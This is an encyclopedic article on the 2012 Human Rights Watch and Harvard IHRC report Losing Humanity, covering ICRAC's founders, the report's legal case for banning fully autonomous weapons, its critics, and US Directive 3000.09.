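# Losing Humanity: the 2012 Human Rights Watch report on fully autonomous weapons and the role of ICRAC

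## The report, the organisations behind it and the ban it asked for

*Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* is a 50-page report by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) at Harvard Law School on fully autonomous weapons, which could pick a target and attack it without a person making the decision. The two organisations released it on 19 November 2012 and called on governments to adopt a preemptive ban, before any army fielded such weapons. They believed that none existed yet, and they wanted the ban chiefly because of the danger to civilians in wartime.

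On the day of release, Human Rights Watch described the report as the first major publication on the subject by a nongovernmental organisation (NGO). The word "major" matters because a small association of academics had been pressing for arms control on military robots since 2009, and a British NGO had called for a ban about eight months earlier.

### The academics and the campaigners

The academics' association was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its four founders were the roboticist Noel Sharkey (University of Sheffield), the physicist Jürgen Altmann (Technical University of Dortmund), and the philosophers Peter Asaro (the New School, New York) and Robert Sparrow (Monash University, Australia). Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that the four had read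 one another's papers before they met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them by electronic link. Since the early 2000s, the planning documents of all the US forces had included weapons that select and engage targets on their own after launch, but governments were not discussing the consequences with one another.

In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders called for an international discussion of arms control. They wanted it to consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They also wanted it to cover the risk that robots make wars easier to start, limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot weapons in space.

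A year later ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin. The founders date it to September 2010, but the resulting statement is from October according to ICRAC's website. The Berlin statement went further than the first one. Its supporters wanted an arms control regime that would prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots, and they held that at least one person must be personally accountable for any decision to use force. They allowed exceptions where automation in weapons had long been customary, or where people needed it for protection against immediate threats. A majority voted for the statement and 21 participants signed it. Others disagreed about its details or its underlying ethics and political strategy, and some could not sign because of the institutions they worked for.

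None of this reached many people. Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) records Sharkey telling a meeting of campaigners in London in April 2013 that the work had mostly "felt like shouting down a wind tunnel". The NGOs, unlike the academics, had experience in getting weapons banned. Human Rights Watch's Arms Division, under its director Steve Goose, had campaigned for the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. It had also worked on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which Goose regarded as proof that states can ban a weapon before it does harm. Human Rights Watch's partner, IHRC, is a clinic where law students do human rights work under supervision.

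The British NGO was Article 36, which works on the policy and law of weapons and takes its name from a treaty provision explained below. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, a veteran of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, had approached ICRAC early on, and some Article 36 staff joined ICRAC. Article 36 dates its call for a ban to March 2012 in both *Killer robots debate gets serious* and *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The political scientist Charli Carpenter put the call in April 2012 on the blog Duck of Minerva, the day *Losing Humanity* came out, but Article 36's own repeated date is the better evidence.

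Article 36's later descriptions of its call also vary in wording. In *Killer Robots*, a policy paper for the organisation, Boillot (2013) describes it as a call to ban "fully autonomous armed robots"; elsewhere the organisation refers to "autonomous weapons". Article 36 says it was the first NGO to demand a ban and credits ICRAC with the groundwork. It was first only if ICRAC does not count as an NGO, since the Berlin signatories had asked for a prohibition in 2010.

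### How the report was made

Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, urged Human Rights Watch to take up the subject. She had come across research on autonomous weapons while writing an article about drones. She told the London meeting that the research left her "completely horrified" and determined to bring NGOs together as they had come together over landmines. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had complained that human rights and humanitarian organisations had left the growth of these technologies "almost entirely unexamined".

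According to Altmann and colleagues, Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012 to ask how the academics' concerns related to the laws of war. Bonnie Docherty then researched and wrote the report with two IHRC students, Julia Fitzpatrick and Trevor Keck. Docherty, whom Harvard Law School named as lead author, was a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch and a senior clinical instructor at IHRC, the report's two publishers. Goose edited the text and Sharkey reviewed its technical content.

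At a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, a month before the report came out, Human Rights Watch and several other NGOs agreed to start the campaign that later took up the report's demand, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) stated at its launch. Carpenter thought Human Rights Watch added weight. Her research on weapons campaigns had led her to think that whether Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross took part explained better than anything else which campaigns became prominent. A full report also committed more thought and money than a press release would have.

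### The duty to review new weapons

International humanitarian law, also known as the laws of war, is the body of treaties and customary rules that limits how armed conflict may be fought. Much of it exists to protect civilians. Most of its rules concern what people do in battle, but Article 36 of Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies long before that. It obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified Protocol I, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

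Human Rights Watch and IHRC read this duty broadly. They wanted states to review modified weapons as well as new ones, starting at the earliest stage of development and continuing up to any decision to produce. Their complaint about existing practice concerned the armed Predator drone. The Predator began as a surveillance aircraft, and adding missiles turned it into a weapon, which they thought required its own legal review. The case mattered for autonomy because a robot might likewise become an autonomous weapon through an upgrade, after lawyers had already approved it for another purpose.

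A weakness of reviews as a safeguard is that each state judges its own weapons, often in private. Boillot noted that Britain reviews the legality of new weapons but does not publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much human control the reviewers required, or whether they asked about it at all.

### What counts as fully autonomous

Human Rights Watch and IHRC start by describing robots as machines that can sense and act according to their programming. Autonomy is a machine's ability to operate without human supervision, and it comes in degrees; a drone that flies itself home after a malfunction has a small degree of autonomy. The two organisations classified weapons using a scheme already common among specialists, based on what role, if any, a person has in the "loop" of choosing a target and firing.

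A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". The Predator and Reaper drones of 2012 were in this category because a person made the final decision to fire. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets "without any human input or interaction". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law-journal article on the US Department of Defense's use of AI, still cites the report for its definition of a human-in-the-loop weapon.

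The proposed ban covers "fully autonomous weapons", which the report defines as all out-of-the-loop weapons and those on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are "effectively" out of the loop. The report's example of the second kind is a swarm of dozens of aircraft overseen by one operator. In principle the operator can stop any of them, but if thirty aircraft each chose a target within the same minute, the operator would have two seconds per target to see what the aircraft had found, decide whether an attack would be lawful and step in. If the definition left out such weapons, a state could avoid the ban by assigning an operator who had no realistic chance of intervening.

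The worry already applied to weapons in service. The C-RAM, an American gun system, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Losing Humanity quotes the robotic warfare expert Peter W. Singer, who says that its operator has about half a second to veto an engagement and that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to keep trusting an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong.

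Judged by supervision alone, the C-RAM seems to have a person on the loop in name only. Human Rights Watch and IHRC still left it outside their definition because, following Sharkey, they considered such systems automatic rather than autonomous. They recommended further study of these systems, and also left for further study exactly how little supervision makes an on-the-loop weapon fully autonomous. This is a gap in a proposal for a treaty, because states would have to know which weapons they were giving up. Human Rights Watch's later *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) instead defines the weapons as systems that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". Under this definition, a person must have real control and not merely be present, but what counts as "meaningful" still has to be specified.

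### How far off the weapons were

Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, a forecast they attributed to "some military and robotics experts". The estimates they collected varied widely. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence thought that artificial intelligence, as opposed to clever automation, might be 5 to 15 years away, and that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. Other experts put humanlike intelligence in weapons much further off, and many thought it impossible.

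Estimates of when fully autonomous weapons will arrive differ partly because people mean different things by the term. Under the report's definition, a weapon is fully autonomous if no person effectively decides what it attacks, however simple the machine is. A crude machine that roamed open ground and fired at anything warm would qualify. Goose partly conceded this in London, where he said the weapons might be 5, 10, 20 or even 30 years away and that it "depends on what you mean by fully autonomous weapons". He expected a state in a hurry to add crude software to an existing platform rather than wait for better AI. Article 36 likewise advised campaigners not to concentrate on very sophisticated systems, because simple ones could be as harmful and would arrive sooner.

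South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot shows how short the step to a fully autonomous weapon could be. In 2010 South Korea installed the robots for testing along the Demilitarized Zone. Their heat and motion sensors could detect a person two miles away by day, and each carried a machine gun and a grenade launcher. A soldier had to give the command to fire, but the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers reported that the robot also had an automatic mode in which it could fire without that command. If so, changing a setting could remove the soldier from the decision.

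The US Department of Defense wrote that people would keep control over lethal decisions "for the foreseeable future", although one of its plans for ground robots listed full autonomy as the ultimate goal. Britain said it "currently" had no intention of building systems that operate without human intervention. Human Rights Watch and IHRC welcomed such statements but pointed out that governments could drop them once the technology improved.

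### The recommendations

Human Rights Watch and IHRC made three recommendations to all states. The first was to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international treaty. The second was to adopt national laws and policies with the same aim. The third was to start reviewing technologies and components that could lead to such weapons, from the beginning of development through testing. Such reviews would go beyond the usual understanding of Article 36 of Protocol I because they would cover technology that nobody has yet made into a weapon.

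The proposed ban covered development and production as well as use because the aim was to act early. Docherty argued that the technology was "alluring" and that the more nations invested in it, the harder it would be to talk them out of it. A ban on use alone would have let that investment go ahead.

The two organisations proposed a professional code of conduct for roboticists and others who research and develop robotic weapons. The code was meant to ensure that engineers considered the legal and ethical problems at every stage, especially with systems that could become fully autonomous. This was much less than the organisations asked of states, since engineers following the code could keep improving autonomy in weapons as long as they kept a person involved.

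*Losing Humanity* also made a narrower request to states than ICRAC had. The Berlin signatories had wanted to restrict the range, payload, endurance and numbers of remotely operated armed vehicles, and to keep robots out of space and away from nuclear weapons. The report recommends none of these measures, and no limits on the drones then flying over Afghanistan. Carpenter thought the narrower scope was an advantage. She wrote that people had been confusing autonomous weapons with drones, and that militaries and humanitarian lawyers were most likely to listen to a case based on protecting civilians.

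## The legal case for a ban and the objections to it

Human Rights Watch and IHRC based their demand for a ban mainly on international humanitarian law. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and use only the force that the military situation requires. They argued that applying these rules takes human judgment, because each decision depends on people's intentions and on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. They concluded that fully autonomous weapons would lack this judgment and so could not comply with the law, and that states should ban them.

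Critics have disputed almost every step of the legal case. The most detailed reply came within three months from Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), he accepted that some autonomous weapons might be unlawful but denied that autonomy by itself would make them so. Human Rights Watch and IHRC answered twelve objections, many of them his, in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014).

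### Distinction

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Uniforms make this easier, but many fighters do not wear them. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting also lose their protection while they do so, so soldiers often have to judge people by their conduct.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC illustrated the difficulty with an example adapted from Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello's work on robots in warfare. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, and would hold fire. A fully autonomous weapon might detect only two armed people and a third person running towards it.

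Schmitt expected machines to gather better evidence than this. He thought software could assign a value to each piece of sensor data and calculate the probability that a target was lawful. Identifying a child would sharply lower that probability, and detecting a weapon would raise it. The children with toy guns in the report's example would trigger both adjustments, so his illustration doesn't show how the software would judge them.

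The law also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if doubt about the person's status is serious enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt admitted that it would be "highly challenging" to write software that measures doubt and takes account of the situation. He thought it possible in theory, with human operators setting the level of doubt at which the weapon must not attack.

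He also objected that Human Rights Watch held machines to a higher standard than people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and still mistook them for Iraqi ones. These cases show that having a person in the loop does not guarantee correct identification. But the Vincennes's instruments were right, whereas in the toy gun example the instruments would be misleading. In 2014 Human Rights Watch and IHRC concentrated on mistakes like the one in the toy gun example. They argued that reading intentions depends on tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and that people understand these because they can identify with other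 people.

Schmitt's most damaging point was that a weapon can be lawful even if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. International humanitarian law bans some weapons outright, such as biological weapons, but restricts only the use of most others. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, yet Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. An autonomous weapon could likewise attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes, without endangering civilians. A weapon would be unlawful in itself only if its owners could never use it discriminately, given its intended purpose.

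This refutes the claim that fully autonomous weapons could never comply with the law. Human Rights Watch and IHRC did not really contest the point. They answered that such cases should not prevent a treaty, because armies do not limit weapons to settings where they are harmless. Defenders of cluster munitions had also cited military targets in empty deserts, but armies then used the munitions widely in populated areas.

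### Proportionality

Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. Schmitt gives the example of an attacker who expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen. The attack is still proportionate if five deaths would not have been excessive.

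In the report's example, a fully autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city and has to weigh the value of killing the leader against the danger to civilians. If a school bus then drives up, the answer may change in seconds. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued that nobody could program a robot in advance for every such situation, and that the weighing involves more than numbers.

Schmitt treated the two sides of the balance, civilian harm and military advantage, separately. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with a formal method that accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the probability that civilians are in nearby buildings, and how those buildings are constructed. He saw no reason why a machine could not do the same. Military advantage was harder to assess, since the value of destroying a tank depends on where the tank is and how the war is going, and he doubted that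 machines would assess it well in the near future. He proposed that people set a very conservative limit on civilian harm for each type of target. The machine could then adjust the limit within rules, for example by allowing more harm if it found a group of tanks instead of a single one.

Under this scheme, people make the value judgments before the attack. Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made this point explicitly in *Out of the Loop* (2013), arguing that moving such decisions earlier does not make them unlawful. Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to attack. A commander who launched the aircraft an hour earlier, for example, would not have known about the bus.

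A strict limit could protect the bus, though, if the aircraft recognised it. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2013) proposed an even simpler rule that a weapon may not fire, or must ask a person first, if it identifies any human within a set distance of the target. They thought that engineers were "a long way off" from machines that could weigh proportionality where civilians are present, and expected responsible states to avoid the problem in early weapons by restricting them more tightly than the law requires. Such a weapon would pass up many lawful attacks, but it would not need a commander's judgment to comply.

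### Military necessity

Military necessity permits the force needed to defeat an enemy, unless the law otherwise forbids it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC applied this principle to a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder is now on the ground, perhaps knocked over by the blast, faking an injury, lightly wounded and easy to capture, or too badly hurt to pose a threat. A sentry that could not tell these apart might shoot again unnecessarily.

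Schmitt objected that military necessity is a principle underlying all of the law, not a separate rule that a weapon could break. He may be right about the classification, but the sentry example still raises a problem, because the law separately protects wounded soldiers who can no longer fight. In 2014 the two organisations discussed wounded and surrendering soldiers under the principle of distinction, where the example fits better.

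### Arkin's ethical governor

The report's main example of a technical solution was the "ethical governor" proposed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The governor is software that checks a robot's decision to attack before its weapon can fire.

The governor works in two steps. First, it checks what the robot has sensed against international humanitarian law and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when to use force. The attack can go ahead only if both the law and the rules allow it and the robot's orders require it. Second, the governor calculates proportionality by assigning numbers to factors such as the chance of a militarily effective strike and the likely damage to civilians. The robot may fire only if the attack meets every constraint and keeps civilian harm to a minimum in relation to the target's military importance.

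Arkin thought that such robots might eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, because they could process more information, would not need to protect themselves and would not act out of anger or fear. He acknowledged that it was too early to know whether the governor would work.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC rejected the idea because they did not believe that software could make the judgments both steps depend on. If the sensors classify the children as armed fighters, the attack will pass the legal check. If nobody can put a number on the value of the enemy leader's death, the calculation has no sound basis. Anderson and Waxman also mentioned the possibility that machines could learn from examples of human decisions about proportionality. This would weaken the complaint that programmers cannot foresee every situation, because a learning system does not need a rule for each one. But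 it would also make the weapon's behavior harder for a commander to predict.

### The Martens Clause and public opinion

The Martens Clause first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. When no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch and IHRC wanted legal reviews of new weapons to apply this test, and used an opinion survey by Arkin as evidence of what the public conscience might be.

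Arkin's survey covered members of the public, researchers, policymakers and military personnel. Respondents found a weapon less acceptable the less control people had over it. More than half considered it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life, whether in open warfare or covert operations. Arkin regarded the results as descriptive because of the sample, so they cannot show what any population thinks. *Losing Humanity* called the evidence anecdotal and acknowledged that it does not create binding law.

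By 2014 the two organisations had a better survey. Charli Carpenter had published a nationally representative online poll of 1,000 Americans in 2013. Of those with a view, 68 per cent opposed the weapons and 32 per cent favoured them. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 per cent were opposed, though a sample of 1,000 probably included few of them. The poll still covered only one country, and leaving out the undecided makes the opposition look larger.

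Schmitt doubted that opinion mattered legally. The Martens Clause applies only where there is no treaty law, and he argued that treaties and custom now cover weapons so thoroughly that the clause is very unlikely to forbid a weapon they allow. Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied that existing treaties cover autonomous weapons only in general terms. They pointed to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, where experts' revulsion seems to have counted for more than agreement that the lasers were already illegal. The laser ban supports using the clause to persuade governments to negotiate, but it is weaker evidence that the clause can make a weapon unlawful without a treaty, since states did write one for lasers.

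### Compassion and the cost of going to war

Two of the arguments in *Losing Humanity* do not depend on the law. The first is that robots lack compassion, and compassion can stop soldiers from killing civilians even when nothing else does. The second is that a dictator might prefer robots to human troops, who sometimes refuse to fire on their own people.

Schmitt answered that emotions also cause atrocities, citing Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied with research on soldiers' reluctance to kill, including the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall's finding that usually only 15 to 20 per cent of American troops in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall had the data for that figure. The research also mostly concerns killing enemy soldiers, so the two organisations had to assume that the reluctance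 is greater with civilians. The point about dictators is harder to dismiss. Even if most troops obey, some armies have refused, and a ruler with a robot force would not face that risk.

The report also warned that leaders who do not have to fear losing soldiers may use force more readily, and that civilians would then suffer more of the harm. Anderson and Waxman thought this argument was morally mistaken, because withholding technology that protects soldiers or civilians in order to discourage leaders from going to war would hold those people "as hostages". They added that some wars are worth fighting, and that people had made the same objection to drones and high-altitude bombing.

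In 2014 Human Rights Watch argued that armies do not need fully autonomous weapons to protect their soldiers, because armed drones already give similar protection while a person makes the final decision to fire. If so, replacing drones with autonomous weapons would do little to lower the political cost of war, which drones have already lowered. This weakens Human Rights Watch's objection that autonomous weapons would lower that cost.

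### What better technology could change

Anderson and Waxman separated predictions about what machines will be able to do from the moral claim that a machine should never decide to kill. Most of the legal case consists of predictions. If a machine could reliably recognise the children's game, hold its fire when the bus arrived and leave the wounded intruder alone, the report's arguments on distinction, proportionality and military necessity would fail. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman saw no basis for ruling this out, since research on machine decision-making was only a couple of decades old. Human Rights Watch and IHRC answered in 2014 that nobody had proved such a machine would work either, and that with so much at stake governments should act before they were certain.

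Better technology would not settle the other arguments. The argument that autonomous weapons make war easier to start gets stronger as the weapons improve. The responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, would matter less often if machines made fewer mistakes, but it would remain. A robot would still feel no compassion, although if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, it would be unclear how much compassion matters in practice.

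Human Rights Watch and IHRC also made a moral claim. They held that delegating decisions over life and death to machines would be wrong even if machines someday made them better than people. Anderson and Waxman thought a weapon should be judged morally by how well it behaves, whether the "package" is human or machine. They also expected attitudes to shift as people came to trust self-driving cars. A permanent ban needs something like the moral claim, because a ban based only on the legal predictions would lose its justification if they turned out to be wrong.

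The argument continued in an exchange between Schwarz and Renic and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, credited Heller with a useful warning against treating autonomous weapons as if they were people, but accused him of being too optimistic about technology. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubted that he and his critics would ever agree on what the weapons could achieve.

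### Ban or regulate

Schmitt argued that even if many fully autonomous weapons would break the law, this would not justify banning all of them, because attackers already have to choose the means that will cause the least civilian harm without giving up military advantage. An army could lawfully use an autonomous weapon only if no other available weapon would achieve the same result with less harm. A ban would therefore matter most where the autonomous weapon was the safest option, and civilians would suffer more harm as a result. Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied that this assumes armies obey the rule, when some have little respect for the law and others might break it in desperate circumstances.

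Schmitt also pointed out that if the weapons could not comply, customary law would already prohibit them. The two organisations answered that a treaty would add a ban on development and production.

Anderson and Waxman thought a ban would fail in practice because the states most likely to build the weapons would be the least likely to give them up. They also expected states to struggle to agree on when a weapon becomes autonomous, since automation advances in small steps. They wanted governments to review their own weapons carefully, explain their standards publicly and build shared expectations with other states, without rushing into a treaty. But they conceded one of the report's main worries, that an operator supposedly supervising a weapon might have too little time or information to intervene.

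Human Rights Watch and IHRC doubted that informal standards would restrain anyone in wartime. They argued that a ban is easier to enforce than regulation because any use is a violation, whereas regulators would have to argue over each attack. A ban is easier to enforce only if outsiders can tell that a weapon chose its own target. That could be hard with a weapon like South Korea's sentry robot, because a setting could be all that determines whether it chooses its own targets.

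Chris Jenks, an American law professor, criticised the ban's scope in *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* (2016). He pointed out that armed forces have since 1980 used weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and that campaigners had not specified which of these a ban would cover. According to the abstract of his talk in the University of Oxford's *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*, more than 30 militaries have such systems, which are defensive and aimed at objects. The criticism is fair, because the 2012 report had left the boundary between fully autonomous weapons and automatic defences for further study.

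Jenks proposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people. It would exempt missile defences and focus on the weapons that most alarm the public. However, it would presumably also exempt weapons that target vehicles, even though vehicles often have people inside.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense adopted a form of regulation in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dated 21 November 2012. This was two days after *Losing Humanity* was published, too soon for the directive to have been a reply. Anderson and Waxman (2017) quote its stated purpose of reducing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

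The directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allowed three kinds of weapon under ordinary procedures:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected;
- autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets;
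- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as electronic jamming.

Any other weapon needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. These officials had to confirm, among other things, that the weapon resisted tampering, that testers had tried it under realistic conditions and lawyers had reviewed it, and that it would finish its attacks within the time its operators intended or else stop or prompt them for instructions.

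Human Rights Watch and IHRC called the directive a "de facto moratorium" of up to ten years on using fully autonomous weapons for lethal force. That reading was generous because, although the ordinary procedures excluded such weapons, senior officials could approve one at any time, and the department could change the policy without asking anyone outside the government.

In January 2023 the department issued a new version. It kept the standard of appropriate human judgment and the two rounds of senior approval, and it set up a working group to advise on the reviews. It also widened the exemption for supervised defensive weapons to cover those protecting uncrewed vehicles. Neither version prohibits fully autonomous weapons or defines what level of human judgment is appropriate, so the department can set a different level for each weapon.

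## What the report took from ICRAC's scholars

Human Rights Watch and IHRC based parts of *Losing Humanity* on the work of three of ICRAC's four founders. Noel Sharkey explained the technology, Peter Asaro had studied how people behave when they supervise machines, and Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon did. The fourth, Jürgen Altmann, worked on arms control between states, and the report includes little on that subject.

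### The sources in the footnotes

Sharkey contributed the most. The researchers interviewed him by telephone on 6 September 2012, about ten weeks before publication. Human Rights Watch cited the interview as early as the second footnote, on what a robot is. Other footnotes, out of 183 in total, cite his emails and several of his papers.

Asaro's 2009 paper, *Modeling the Moral User*, was about designing the controls of remotely operated weapons to help operators make better moral decisions. Human Rights Watch and IHRC used it to support their doubts that software could calculate proportionality, which Asaro described as abstract, hard to quantify and dependent on context. They also used his work on automation bias to help argue that a supervisor can be present without being in control. Automation bias is a problem for the campaigners too, because a person who has to approve every shot may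 also defer to the machine. Asaro proposed better controls as the remedy, which the report does not recommend.

Besides ICRAC's founders, Human Rights Watch and IHRC relied on the political scientist Armin Krishnan, whose book *Killer Robots* came out in 2009, on Peter W. Singer, and on Ronald Arkin, whose ethical governor they rejected. None of these three seems to have belonged to ICRAC. Krishnan came closest, as he signed the Berlin statement and Singer and Arkin did not. His curriculum vitae (Krishnan 2019) lists a talk at the Berlin workshop on limits for armed unmanned vehicles, but not membership of ICRAC.

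The report appears never to name ICRAC. It introduces Sharkey as a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, and treats the other founders as individual academics too. Readers would not learn that the three had started an association that wanted autonomous weapons prohibited, and might take their agreement for three unconnected opinions. The opinions were partly separate, since Sparrow published his argument two years before ICRAC existed. The report therefore draws more on the scholars' own papers than on anything they wrote together as ICRAC.

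### Automatic and autonomous machines

Sharkey distinguished automatic from autonomous machines. An automatic machine carries out a programmed sequence of operations in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting cars in a factory. An autonomous machine also follows a program, but it works in open, unstructured surroundings and uses information from sensors to adjust what it does. Autonomy in this sense requires neither consciousness nor free will.

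Human Rights Watch and IHRC applied the distinction to defensive weapons already in service. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, identifies which are threats, fires at them and checks whether it has destroyed them. Israel's Iron Dome detects incoming rockets by radar and alerts an operator, who has very little time to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Both systems have a narrow task. Few objects approach a warship the way a missile does, so the Phalanx can follow fixed rules without interpreting anyone's intentions.

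The report's definition therefore excludes such systems. But the two organisations treated them as precursors of fully autonomous weapons, and were still calling the Phalanx and Iron Dome precursors in 2015, according to the news site Common Dreams.

The weakness of Sharkey's distinction is that it depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. A Phalanx in a strait crowded with airliners and small boats operates in a much less structured environment than one in mid-ocean, even with the same software. A treaty based on the distinction would have to regulate where states switch a weapon on as well as which weapons they own.

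On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, Mark Gubrud, a physicist and ICRAC member, proposed another way to separate permitted weapons from banned ones. Writing for himself and not for ICRAC, Gubrud (2012) said in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that any credible treaty would need an exception for defences like the Phalanx. His exception depended on how the weapon is used. The weapon would have to defend an inhabited place or vehicle against incoming weapons, and stay off until there was warning of an attack. People would have to supervise it continuously and be accountable if they failed to stop an error they could have seen. These conditions are easier to write into a treaty than a judgment about how structured an environment is.

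Gubrud also pointed to a harder case, the sensor-fuzed weapon. It scatters fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and attack a single target. The treaty banning cluster munitions exempts it because it is less dangerous to civilians. Gubrud saw no reason for a broad definition of autonomous weapons to exclude it. Sharkey's distinction does not clearly exclude it either, since the submunitions search for targets on an open battlefield.

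### Who is responsible for an unlawful killing

The report took the idea of a responsibility gap from Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow believed that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, and he considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. Human Rights Watch and IHRC added the manufacturer and gave a reason for rejecting each of the four.

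Sparrow argued that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less a commander's orders determine what it does, until blaming the commander becomes unfair. The commander is otherwise the obvious person to hold responsible, because officers already answer for weapons that sometimes miss. Human Rights Watch and IHRC added that under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A commander who had been warned that a robot would attack civilians might be liable, but one who had no warning probably would not.

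A programmer who deliberately wrote software to kill civilians would be guilty, and one who was careless might be. But if the machine makes its own choices, even a careful programmer cannot predict them all, and Sparrow thought this unpredictability was part of what autonomy means.

Manufacturers rarely pay damages for what armies do with their weapons, especially if they disclosed the risks to the buyer. Human Rights Watch and IHRC doubted that any company would sell autonomous weapons if it had to pay for every unlawful death. Victims would also have to bring the lawsuits themselves, and people who have lost their homes in a war can seldom afford to sue a company in another country.

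The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that punishing something makes sense only if it can suffer, and the two organisations thought victims would get no satisfaction from punishing a robot. Thomas Hellström disagreed in a 2013 journal issue that ICRAC's founders edited. According to Altmann and colleagues' summary of his article, he wanted to divide responsibility between people and robots, and thought it might eventually make sense to punish or reward robots that learn from experience. The editors called this conclusion controversial.

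The main objection, which Schmitt made in his reply to the report, is that the commander is responsible for choosing to use the weapon. Even if nobody controls a particular attack, people program the weapon and decide where to send it, and an officer who sends it somewhere it cannot operate lawfully can be prosecuted. Gubrud, a member of ICRAC, raised the same objection. Commanders send soldiers into battle knowing that some may misjudge a situation, and he asked whether taking the same risk with a machine was "fundamentally different". One difference is that a court can try a soldier who misjudges, but when a robot does, it can try only the people who built or sent it.

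Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They agreed that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. They were concerned about a commander who deploys the weapon in good faith, only for it to kill civilians. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which a machine does not have, so the robot would have committed no crime for which its commander could be responsible. The commander might also have been unable to foresee the attack or stop it in time, and could not punish the robot afterwards.

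The two organisations found civil claims against the makers and users "virtually impossible, at least in the United States", as Common Dreams reported, because American law protects the armed forces and their contractors from most such lawsuits. A government could compensate victims without anyone having to prove fault, but the organisations wanted more than compensation. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author, said that without accountability there would be no deterrence, no retribution for victims and no social condemnation of those responsible.

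*Mind the Gap* makes a good case that existing law is inadequate, but states could change the law, for example by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon carelessly. Such a law would cover reckless officers but not an officer who took every reasonable precaution, and convicting that officer would be unfair for the reason Sparrow gave in 2007.

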